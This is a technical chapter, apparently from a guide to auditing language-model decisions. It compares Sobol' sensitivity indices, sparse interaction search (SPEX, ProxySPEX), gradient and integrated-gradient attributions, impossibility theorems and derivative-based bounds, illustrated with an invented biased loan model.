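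### Sobol' indices for the parts of one input

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses total indices to explain how neural networks classify images. Its method divides each image into a grid of 121 regions and fades each region towards a plain background by an amount between 0 and 1. The amounts come from a *quasi-random sequence*, which covers the possible combinations more evenly than independent random draws. The remaining steps are the two-matrix method with Jansen's formula. With 32 rows per matrix, this takes $32 \times (121+2) = 3{,}936$ model runs per image.

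The explanations were tested by deleting the most important regions first and tracking how fast the network's score for its original answer fell. Lower results are better. On one network, total indices scored 0.121 and Integrated Gradients, a method that needs the network's derivatives, scored 0.123. Integrated Gradients did better on the other three networks, for example scoring 0.095 against 0.109 on VGG16. Total indices therefore came close to the best gradient method while using only the networks' outputs. In a separate test, computing them took about 6.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for a simple gradient.

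The grid makes this practical, but it assumes that each region acts as a unit. If a region contains one detail that raises the score and another detail that lowers it, the index can't separate their effects. An auditor who masks whole sentences instead of words makes the same compromise.

Fel and colleagues also tried the method on film reviews, removing words completely instead of fading them. They deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 texts, again in order of importance, for two language models:

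| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |
| Total index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Total index with a sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |

The sign in the third row shows whether the score rises or falls when only that word is missing. This is useful because a word that counts against the model's answer can have a large total index even though deleting it raises the score.

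The simplest method did best. Fel and colleagues explain that their masks removed half of the words on average, often including the ones that mattered most. When they removed far fewer words, the result for BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as removing one word at a time. The test also favours methods that use nearly complete texts, since it starts from the full review.

An auditor who cares about ordinary prompts should likewise mask only a few words at a time, but this makes interactions between words harder to measure. If each word has a 5% chance of being masked, two particular words are masked together in only one version in 400.

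### Finding a few strong interactions

A hundred words form almost 5,000 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five. SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, can search all of these because it assumes *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the coefficients are far from zero.

Reasonable evidence supports this assumption. On multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues used only the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions to reproduce a model's scores for all the masked versions with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions in language models were close to zero.

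SPEX runs the model on planned sets of masks, which combine the coefficients into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are strong, many of the sums contain only one strong coefficient, plus many small ones that act as noise. SPEX then identifies which words that strong coefficient belongs to.

To do this, SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen group of words switched, masking those that were kept and keeping those that were masked. The switch reverses the sign of an interaction's coefficient if the group contains an odd number of the interaction's words, and otherwise leaves the sign unchanged. Each group therefore gives one yes/no clue about which words are in the interaction. Testing 1,000 words individually would take 1,000 switches, but for an interaction of up to five words, about 50 well-chosen groups are enough. The small coefficients in the sum will make some clues wrong, so Kang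 and colleagues choose the groups using an *error-correcting code*, a technique from digital communications that recovers a message even if some bits are wrong. After identifying an interaction, SPEX subtracts it from the other sums, which can leave one of them with a single strong coefficient.

The number of model calls SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the number of words in the prompt. With the other settings fixed, going from 100 words to 1,000 increases the number of calls by only about 50%. But if a longer prompt has more strong interactions, SPEX needs more sums and therefore more calls.

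Kang and colleagues measured *faithfulness*, the share of variance that the recovered formula predicts in the scores of randomly masked versions. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each word one number. In one test, SPEX was used to explain an answer based on 128 sentences from several articles. The strongest three-sentence interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

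They also tested GPT-4o mini on a trick question in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, though a single example can't establish that.

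Interactions can also be hard to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations were a flat list of relevant pieces, so agreement with them doesn't show that people can understand the interactions.

SPEX can fail if the scores are not sparse. When many interactions have similar strength, several fall into the same sum and their clues conflict, so the method may recover the wrong set of words or none at all. An auditor should therefore check the formula's predictions on new masked versions. Low faithfulness means the list of interactions is incomplete or wrong.

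### Building large interactions from small ones

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by also assuming *hierarchy*, meaning that when several words interact strongly, smaller sets of those words usually have strong effects too. To test this, they used SPEX to list the strongest interactions in 20 examples each of film-review classification and image captioning, then removed one word (or image region) at a time from each interaction. On average, the remaining set was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

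ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Mask each input at random with an even chance, and run the model on a few thousand versions.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the scores. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the remaining errors of the previous ones.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which takes no more model calls, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
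4. If it improves predictions on held-out versions, estimate the size of these coefficients again by regression.

For 100 inputs, the tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful on average than LASSO, a linear regression that gives each input one coefficient. As the number of calls grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped.

Dropping the smaller coefficients loses some accuracy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes the desired measure directly from the trees without this step. ProxySPEX's results get closer to ProxySHAP's when it keeps more coefficients, but the calculation becomes much slower.

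Accounting for interactions sometimes isn't worth the extra evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that combine information from different words) that a Llama model needs for mathematics. A method that ignores interactions did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. The comparison is limited, because Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments.

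Assuming hierarchy is risky in a bias audit. Boosted trees performed poorly when Butler and colleagues simulated scores that depended on ten random sets of five inputs but on none of their subsets. The algorithm grows a tree by choosing the split that most reduces error. If an interaction has no smaller terms, splitting on any one of its inputs doesn't reduce the error, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the first split.

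The invented loan model has this structure, because identity and format matter only together. With four factors, chance imbalances in the sample would probably lead the trees to the interaction anyway. With hundreds, they might not, and the auditor would miss a 16-point gap between applicants. Testing an interaction directly is safer if the auditor already suspects it.

### More than 10,000 inputs

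*Given-data* methods estimate Sobol' indices from existing random samples. To estimate an input's first-order index, the auditor sorts the samples into bins by the value of that input, calculates the variance of the score in each bin, and averages these variances. The average estimates the variance that remains once the input is fixed, and the auditor calculates the index from it as in the two-matrix method. The same samples can be used for every input, so adding inputs does not necessarily require more model calls. When inputs have two levels, the method is closely related to comparing the average scores at each level in a fully randomised audit.

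*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to image-processing networks on simulated analogue chips. The inputs were random errors in the networks' weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The study used 50,000 samples for a network with 10,696 weights and 750,000 samples for one with 174,128.

They also found a bias in the usual choice of bins, which puts the same number of samples in each. If an input follows a bell curve, the outermost bins are wide. When the score changes quickly there, the input itself makes the score vary within a bin, but the method attributes this variation to other inputs. In one test with 50 bins, an index was still clearly too low with 100,000 samples. Bins of equal width did better because few samples fell into the extreme ones. Using more bins would also reduce the bias,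 but each would contain fewer samples and give a noisier estimate. The bias could affect an input such as an applicant's income, but not a masked word, which has only two values.

With many inputs, small errors add up. Portone and colleagues tested a function with 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices sum to 0.35. With 1,000 samples, the positive estimates summed to 4.37. Since a true index can't be below zero, Portone and colleagues used the negative values to estimate the standard deviation of the noise, then discarded every estimate below four times that standard deviation. The remaining estimates summed to 0.18 with 1,000 samples and 0.29 with 100,000.

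The rule thus removes real but weak effects along with the noise. It works best when a few inputs have most of the influence. If hundreds of words each shift the score slightly, an auditor could discard all of them and wrongly conclude that none of the wording matters.

This method also estimates only first-order indices, so it would miss the effects of identity and format in the loan model. In the test function, the other 65% of the variance came from interactions.

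In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) also applied Sobol'-style indices to the internal components of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They changed the output of one component at a time, either setting it to zero or replacing it with the output from a similar prompt. On factual questions, replacing the output of an early component of GPT-2 small gave an index 2.3 times as large as setting it to zero. This component ranked first of 24 by the effect of replacement, but between 9th and 13th by three standard methods. Masking a name in a prompt might likewise understate its effect, because a missing name may disturb the model less than a different one.

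### Unstable interactions behind unchanged answers

Qin and colleagues used Harsanyi interactions to study how changing a question's layout affects the interactions among its words. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They masked words in the question and its options but left the template intact. They tested every combination of masked words, so a question with 13 maskable words needed 8,192 model calls per template.

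When a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model apparently no longer connected dogs with not laying eggs.

Across the dataset, when the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. When the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions still reversed sign, more than doubled or more than halved. In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed in one of these ways.

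The score for this instability runs from 0 to 2. An interaction that reverses its sign gets 2, and one that grows to about four and a half times its size gets 1.27. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 1.268, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, averaged 1.752. Besides model size, lower instability was also associated with fine-tuning on instructions, putting worked examples in the prompt, and using all of the model's parameters for every word instead of sending words to different "expert" parts. These mainly stabilised interactions among only a few words, which were already the most stable.

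Interactions among many words were the least stable, but this may be partly due to how they are calculated. An interaction among $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores. Suppose a new template shifts every score by a small independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effect of a single word would then shift by about 0.14, but an interaction among ten words would shift by about 3.2. Kang and colleagues avoided Harsanyi interactions in their search because they can amplify small variations in the scores. The shifts in real models are probably not independent, so the amplification may be weaker than in this example.

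The unstable interactions are also computed from questions with words removed. Two templates may produce the same answer to the full question but different scores when half its words are missing, and that difference need not affect any real user. Still, models with less stable interactions tended to change their answers more often, so the measure reflects actual behaviour to some extent. An auditor could use it to choose which prompts to test in more layouts. But if the decision and its probability stay the same in every version of the full prompt, unstable interactions alone don't show that the layout affects applicants.

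## Gradient attributions and what they can miss

ProxySPEX needs more than a thousand model calls to explain one 100-word prompt. A *gradient attribution* can score every word by running the prompt once and working backwards through the model's calculation. It needs so few calls because it uses the model's derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes. Replacing one word with another is a much larger change, and most of the method's errors come from this mismatch.

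### From words to derivatives

A language model splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The model's layers turn the embeddings into a probability for every token that could come next. Derivatives require numeric inputs, so the auditor takes them with respect to the embeddings rather than the words. Each derivative measures how the output would change if one number in an embedding were slightly larger.

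The auditor first picks one output to explain, such as the log-probability of "approve", and runs the model normally to get its value. A *backward pass* then applies the chain rule from the output back to the embeddings, which gives the derivative of the log-probability with respect to every number in every embedding. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scores the tokens in a model's written reasoning with two backward passes, however long the reasoning is. Removing the tokens one at a time would take an extra run for each.

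Gradient attribution requires the output to be a number that changes smoothly. A decision coded 1 or 0 has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where the derivative is undefined. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that earlier gradient methods explain a single log-likelihood or *logit* (the raw number a model computes for a token before converting it to a probability), although the model produces a whole distribution over tokens. For a loan decision, the difference between the logits of "approve" and "deny" is a sensible choice because it determines which answer is more likely, but there is no such obvious choice for a long written assessment.

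To compute a gradient, an auditor also needs the model's parameters or a supplier that will run the backward pass. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers has the parameters, but log-probabilities from a commercial supplier are not enough. Rauba and colleagues add that gradient methods need a standard answer format or a known right answer.

### Three ways to score a word

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, $f$ the output to explain, and $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ the list of derivatives for that token. The three most common scores are

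$$\text{gradient norm: } \lVert g_i \rVert_2, \qquad \text{gradient times input: } x_i^\top g_i,$$

$$\text{integrated gradients: } (x_i - x'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The *gradient norm* is the Euclidean length of the vector $g_i$. It measures how fast the output changes when the embedding moves in the direction that affects the output most. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the output.

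*Gradient times input* multiplies each number in a word's embedding by the output's derivative with respect to that number, then adds up the results. This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding were replaced by zeros. The sign indicates whether the word raises or lowers the output relative to that baseline, but an embedding of all zeros doesn't correspond to any word.

Suppose a name has the embedding $(2, 1)$, and the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to that embedding are $(0.3, -0.4)$. The gradient norm is 0.5 and gradient times input is 0.2, but neither number estimates the effect of switching to another name. If the other name has the embedding $(1, 3)$, the auditor can estimate that effect by taking the dot product of the difference between the embeddings, $(-1, 2)$, and the same derivatives. The result is a change of −1.1 in the log-probability, which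 would cut the probability to about a third. Of the three calculations, this one is the closest to a minimal pair, though it needs both names to have the same number of tokens.

*Integrated gradients* averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input. *GrAInS* (2025) describes masked or zero embeddings as typical baselines. In practice the auditor replaces the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. For a sufficiently smooth function, all the token scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the prompt and the baseline. This property is called *completeness*.

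### Saturation

A slope can be almost zero at a point even though a larger change would have a large effect. Take the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}},$$

which stays close to 0 for small $x$, rises steeply around 0.5 and then stays close to 1. At $x = 0.05$ the slope is about 0.0025. Moving $x$ to 0.95 nevertheless takes the output from 0.0001 to 0.9999. These are several estimates of that change:

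| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Slope at 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Slope and second derivative at 0.05 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients from 0.05 to 0.95, 2 steps | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients from 0.05 to 0.95, 5 steps | 1.09 |
| Integrated gradients from 0.05 to 0.95, 20 steps | 1.00 |
| Evaluating the function at both ends | 1.00 |

The second derivative describes how the slope itself changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second-derivative information to gradient scores, and its method ranked above the others in the paper's own tests. Here, adding the second derivative improves the estimate tenfold, but the estimate still misses 98% of the change because the function is also nearly straight at 0.05.

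Integrated gradients works in this example because the line from the baseline to the input crosses the steep part of the function. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 0.05, the attribution would be less than 0.0001. That would correctly measure the difference in output between those two values, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the input hardly matters.

An auditor can avoid some saturation by measuring the output in log-odds. For the function above, the log-odds are $20(x - 0.5)$, a straight line, so the slope at any point predicts the whole change exactly. The log-probability of an answer still flattens out when the model is nearly certain of it. With two possible answers, its derivative is the derivative of the log-odds times $1 - p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. At $p = 0.9986$, this shrinks every word's score by a factor of about 700. Using log-odds removes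 the saturation in this last step, but earlier layers also contain functions that flatten out.

Words make the problem worse because each token has one fixed embedding. Replacing a name moves the input from one point to another, with no possible prompt in between. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a faithful attribution partly by whether its scores predict the effects of changes people would make. It argues that gradients fail this requirement because local sensitivity does not match the size of those changes. Integrated gradients covers the whole distance, but the points along its line are mixtures of embeddings that no user could type. Its scores still add up correctly, but each word's share of the total can depend on the model's behaviour at inputs that never occur.

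### A gradient explanation of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use gradients to explain why models respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. They compare the *hidden states* of two prompts, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer on the way to its answer. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states at some layer, $\Delta h$ the difference between them, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

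$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) = \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top \Delta h + O(\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2).$$

They drop the last term, the remainder, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two lists of numbers by the product of their lengths:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

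If the right-hand side is small, the two prompts should give nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu calculated this bound for 11 models with about 100 million to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They took 500 items from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each item into 12 templates. They also used 500 items from Alpaca, a dataset of open-ended instructions. For Llama3.2-3B on science questions, the gradient shrank from layer to layer while the distance between the prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound rose overall. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled pictures of the same class together.

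The paper then compares the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure. For each question, PromptSensiScore averages the difference in correctness (1 or 0) between pairs of templates, and it then averages the results over all questions. Within each model series, a higher bound went with a higher score. The abstract calls the correlation strong, but the paper shows only fitted lines without a stated coefficient, and each series contains only two or three models.

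In another test, they copied one prompt's hidden state into the run of the other prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the log-probability of the right answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without copying, a 12-fold difference in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. They take this to confirm that the distance causes the sensitivity. But it only weakly supports the bound, because copying the final hidden state would remove the difference in any model, whatever its gradients.

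A more serious problem is that the derivation drops the remainder, so the inequality is only an approximation and doesn't guarantee an upper limit. Liu and Chu justify dropping it by assuming that prompts with the same meaning have similar hidden states, but their own measurements show that the distance between those states becomes large. For the saturating function above, the same formula gives a "bound" of 0.002 for a change that is 450 times larger. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and propose adding second-order terms.

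A large bound doesn't mean the answer will change either, since the two hidden states may differ mostly in directions that don't affect it. For example, when Liu and Chu used a random digit instead of the option letter as the token $y$ in an additional test, the bound went up, but the actual difference in log-probability went down considerably.

The comparison with the image classifier also uses two different scales. The classifier's features were rescaled to length 1, so no distance between them could exceed 2. A distance of 70 between hidden states is possible only without this rescaling. Some of the growth in distance across layers may therefore come from the hidden states getting longer, rather than from their directions becoming less alike.

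Their last result doesn't depend on gradients. They regressed the logit of the next token on the template and the question, and found that the template explained more of the variance in every model except the two smallest GPT-2 models. With every question in every template, these shares are first-order indices. But a template can raise the logits of all the answers together without changing which one wins. Suppose the logits for a loan application are

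$$\text{approve: } 10 + 5T + C, \qquad \text{deny: } 10 + 5T - C,$$

where $T$ is +1 or −1 depending on the template and $C$ is +1 or −1 depending on the case. The template explains 25/26, or 96%, of the variance in the "approve" logit, yet the difference between the logits is $2C$, so the decision depends entirely on the case. Something similar may have happened in the real test. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, and a model is probably more likely to produce any of the letters after "Answer:". Repeating the regression on the difference between two answers' logits would show how much of the template's influence reaches the decision.

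### Why a zero attribution doesn't mean no dependence

Integrated gradients looks safer than a plain gradient because it covers the whole distance from the baseline and its scores add up. In the invented loan model, these properties hide the bias. Take the strong applicant from group A with a favourable opinion and a table, who scores 84. For the baseline, take the weak applicant from group B with an unfavourable opinion and a paragraph, who scores 32. If the ±1 codes can take values in between, the results are:

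| Factor | Score lost by switching only this factor | Estimate from the plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Opinion | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Identity | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Format | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The last column sums to 52, the difference between 84 and 32, as completeness requires. Identity gets zero because its slope is $8F$ and $F$ runs from −1 to +1 along the line, so the two halves cancel. The plain gradient gives the right answer at this prompt because the formula is linear in each factor separately. At a prompt in paragraph format, the gradient for identity would have the opposite sign.

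*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure is general. The theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions under mild smoothness requirements, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

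The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as "the output doesn't respond to this feature" or "the output rises with it". The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to choose between them. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the rule detects the second behaviour, and *specificity* is the probability that it correctly recognises the first, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

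$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

For a function of one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The proof uses this to give the attribution any value by changing the model far from the input, while leaving its behaviour near the input the same. Suppose a score depends only on age, rising from 60 at age 30 to 80 at age 40, then falling by two points a year. With age 30 as the baseline, a 50-year-old's age gets an attribution of $60 - 60 = 0$, although each further year lowers the score by two points. Similarly, a positive attribution doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the score.

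The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that doesn't, provided the change in the feature is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. In the saturation example, a change of 0.9 is far too large.

They also tested whether real networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten small networks, none of them language models, on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every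 method was close to guessing.

Their alternative is to ask the model directly. The auditor draws random values of the features within the range of interest, runs the model on each, and concludes that it is sensitive if any output departs from its reference value. To guarantee detection, the auditor must know a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the response could be a spike too narrow to find. With $p$ features that each vary over a range $\delta$, and an effect of at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of detecting it after $n$ runs is

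$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n.$$

For ten features, $L = 1$, a 5% range and a 1% effect, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. The formula gives about 22,000, compared with 5 for one feature and about 200 million for twenty. They prove that no other scheme can do much better against the worst possible model. An auditor who only wants to compare a short list of names at one prompt has an easier task, because running the model on each name gives the answer without any assumption about $L$.

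### Replies to the theorem

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a linear summary obviously can't capture a highly non-linear model. It proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features together. Its criticism is only partly fair, because although Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem needs a rich class of possible models, the individual models that cause the failure can be simple, like the age example. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$. At the point they study, with a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

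*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once. This is a misreading, because integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. The problem is that satisfying them doesn't let a user infer how the model behaves. The paper's practical advice is better. Every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline and the path, so a study should report them. In the loan model, moving the baseline to zero on all four codes changes identity's attribution from 0 to 4.

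*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. This matters more to someone who wants a ranking that survives retraining than to an auditor testing one fixed model.

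Plain gradients are not a safe choice, though Bilodeau and colleagues' results could suggest that they are. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show why in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if learning it makes the set of models that remain possible less complex, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. A gradient at one point is not informative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable and its outputs are bounded, because someone can bend the function in a tiny region to give it any slope at that point without changing its values at the other points of interest.

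If a function's slopes are limited, a guarantee that its gradient changes slowly within some distance of the input is enough to make the gradient informative. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply such guarantees with their explanations, and they doubt that explanations without them can satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. They expect many of their results to extend to other gradient methods, but they leave the question open for integrated gradients because that method covers a larger region. An auditor can look for instability by computing gradients at several nearby prompts, though agreement among those gradients doesn't prove that the gradient is stable everywhere between the prompts.

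### Tests on language models

These theorems concern guarantees, and a method without guarantees may still work on the models people use. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took 60 cases in which a language model had failed a task and altered the input according to each method's scores. The gradient led to a fix in 58 cases. Two methods that pass the output's score back through the layers by special rules led to a fix in all 60, and their scores were more concentrated on the most relevant tokens. Finding one influential token is easier than measuring the influence of every token, so the gradient's result doesn't show that the rest of its scores are accurate.

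*GrAInS* used attributions to choose which tokens to use in adjusting a model's behaviour, and found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient or an average of gradients at noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients work much better on some tasks than others. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, then masking those tokens instead. A good attribution should produce a large gap between the two results. The gap was 61.6 points for reading comprehension, but 14.6 for factual recall and 11.1 for the sentiment of film reviews. With the top tokens masked, the model still scored 81.3 on the reviews, possibly because the remaining words expressed the same opinion.

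*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also scored learned edits to a model's hidden states with RelP, an alternative to integrated gradients, and compared each score with the measured effect of removing that edit. The median rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.16 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Integrated gradients did better in the same comparison. Correlations as low as RelP's would be of little use for deciding which of two words had more influence.

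Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that a comparison is fair only if every method keeps the same amount of the input. *ICE* (2026) evaluated gradients and attention weights (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) for seven models in six languages, and found that the results depended on how the test altered the text. Gradients scored 73.4% against 59.6% for attention with one model in French, while attention was slightly ahead with another in German.

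Masked text is also often unlike the model's usual input. When a placeholder replaced the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, the detector in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* flagged 99.9% of the resulting texts as unusual for the instruction-tuned Gemma model. A gradient attribution can therefore fail a masking test because the unusual input disrupts the model's behavior, even if its scores would predict the effect of replacing the same words with natural text.

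In an audit of names or remarks, the natural replacement is the other level of the factor. An auditor with access to the parameters can use gradients to estimate the effects of thousands of possible names, then run the model on those with the largest estimates. Because of saturation, the auditor should also run the model on a random sample of the names with small estimates before concluding that they don't matter.

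## Cost and reliability as the number of inputs grows

A total index covers the whole input distribution but can take a thousand model calls per factor. A gradient takes little compute, but it describes only one prompt. Engineers who study computer simulations use a measure between the two, the *derivative-based global measure*, which averages the squared derivative with respect to one input over many random settings of all the inputs. A theorem connects this average to the total index, so a low average can prove that an input hardly matters. The theorem doesn't cover swapping one word for another, but it shows what a gradient would have to measure before an auditor could rely on it.

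### Bounding a total index with slopes

For a score $f$ with numeric inputs, the measure for input $i$ is

$$\nu_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X)\right)^2\right].$$

Squaring the slopes before averaging them stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If the codes in the invented loan model could take any value, the slope for identity would be $8F$, which is +8 in tables and −8 in paragraphs. The average slope would be zero, but the average squared slope would be 64.

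Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey the results that link $\nu_i$ to the total index. The main one rests on a *Poincaré inequality*, which expresses the idea that a function with small slopes can't stray far from its mean. For a function $g$ of one input,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g(X)) \le C \cdot E[g'(X)^2],$$

where the constant $C$ depends only on the input's distribution. The best constant is $1/\pi^2$, about 0.10, for an input that is uniform between 0 and 1, and it is 1 for a normal input with a standard deviation of 1. Now fix all the inputs except $i$, apply the inequality to the score as a function of $x_i$ alone, and average both sides over the settings of the others. The left side becomes the numerator of the total index, so

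$$T_i \le \frac{C\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The bound can be far too high. For the steep curve $1/(1+e^{-20(x-0.5)})$ from the discussion of saturation, with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared slope is 3.33 and the variance is 0.20, so the bound is $3.33/(\pi^2 \times 0.20) = 1.69$. This is uninformative because no index exceeds 1.

A high bound is uninformative, but a low one still rules an input out. Kucherenko and Iooss calculate both quantities for a standard test function with eight inputs:

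| Input | Total index | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.788 | 3.83 |
| Second | 0.242 | 1.18 |
| Third | 0.034 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| Fifth to eighth, each | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The bound is about five times too high in every row. It is useless for the first two inputs, but it proves that each of the last four accounts for at most 0.05% of the variance.

The method has worked well in engineering. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) revisited a simulation of flooding on the French river Vienne, with 37 uncertain inputs. An earlier study had found bounds close to zero for 32 of them. The 2018 paper replaced the older constants for truncated normal inputs, which were much too large, with exact ones. This lowered the bound for the river's discharge from 1.50 to 0.235, almost the same as the estimated total index of 0.239, and showed that one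 more input was negligible.

A large $\nu_i$, however, is poor evidence that an input matters. Suppose the score is $X_1 + 0.1\sin(20\pi X_2)$, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The second input adds small, rapid ripples. Its mean squared slope is almost 20 times the first input's, but its total index is only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for the first. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two measures can rank inputs very differently when the model is highly nonlinear.

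The auditor also has to estimate $\nu_i$, and an estimate from too few points can be too low to give a valid upper bound. On the steep curve, 92% of the mean squared slope comes from the middle fifth of the range. Ten random points all miss that fifth about 11% of the time, and when they do, the estimated bound averages about 0.17, although the input's true index is 1. In one of Kucherenko and Iooss's tests, estimated bounds could fall below the total indices with fewer than 30 points.

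*Weighted* inequalities can make the bound tighter by counting slopes more in some parts of the input's range than in others. For a uniform input, the weight $x(1-x)/2$ gives the exact total index if the score is linear in that input, whereas the plain bound is 22% too high. On the steep curve, the same weight loosens the bound from 1.69 to 2.06, because the weight is largest in the middle, where the curve is steepest.

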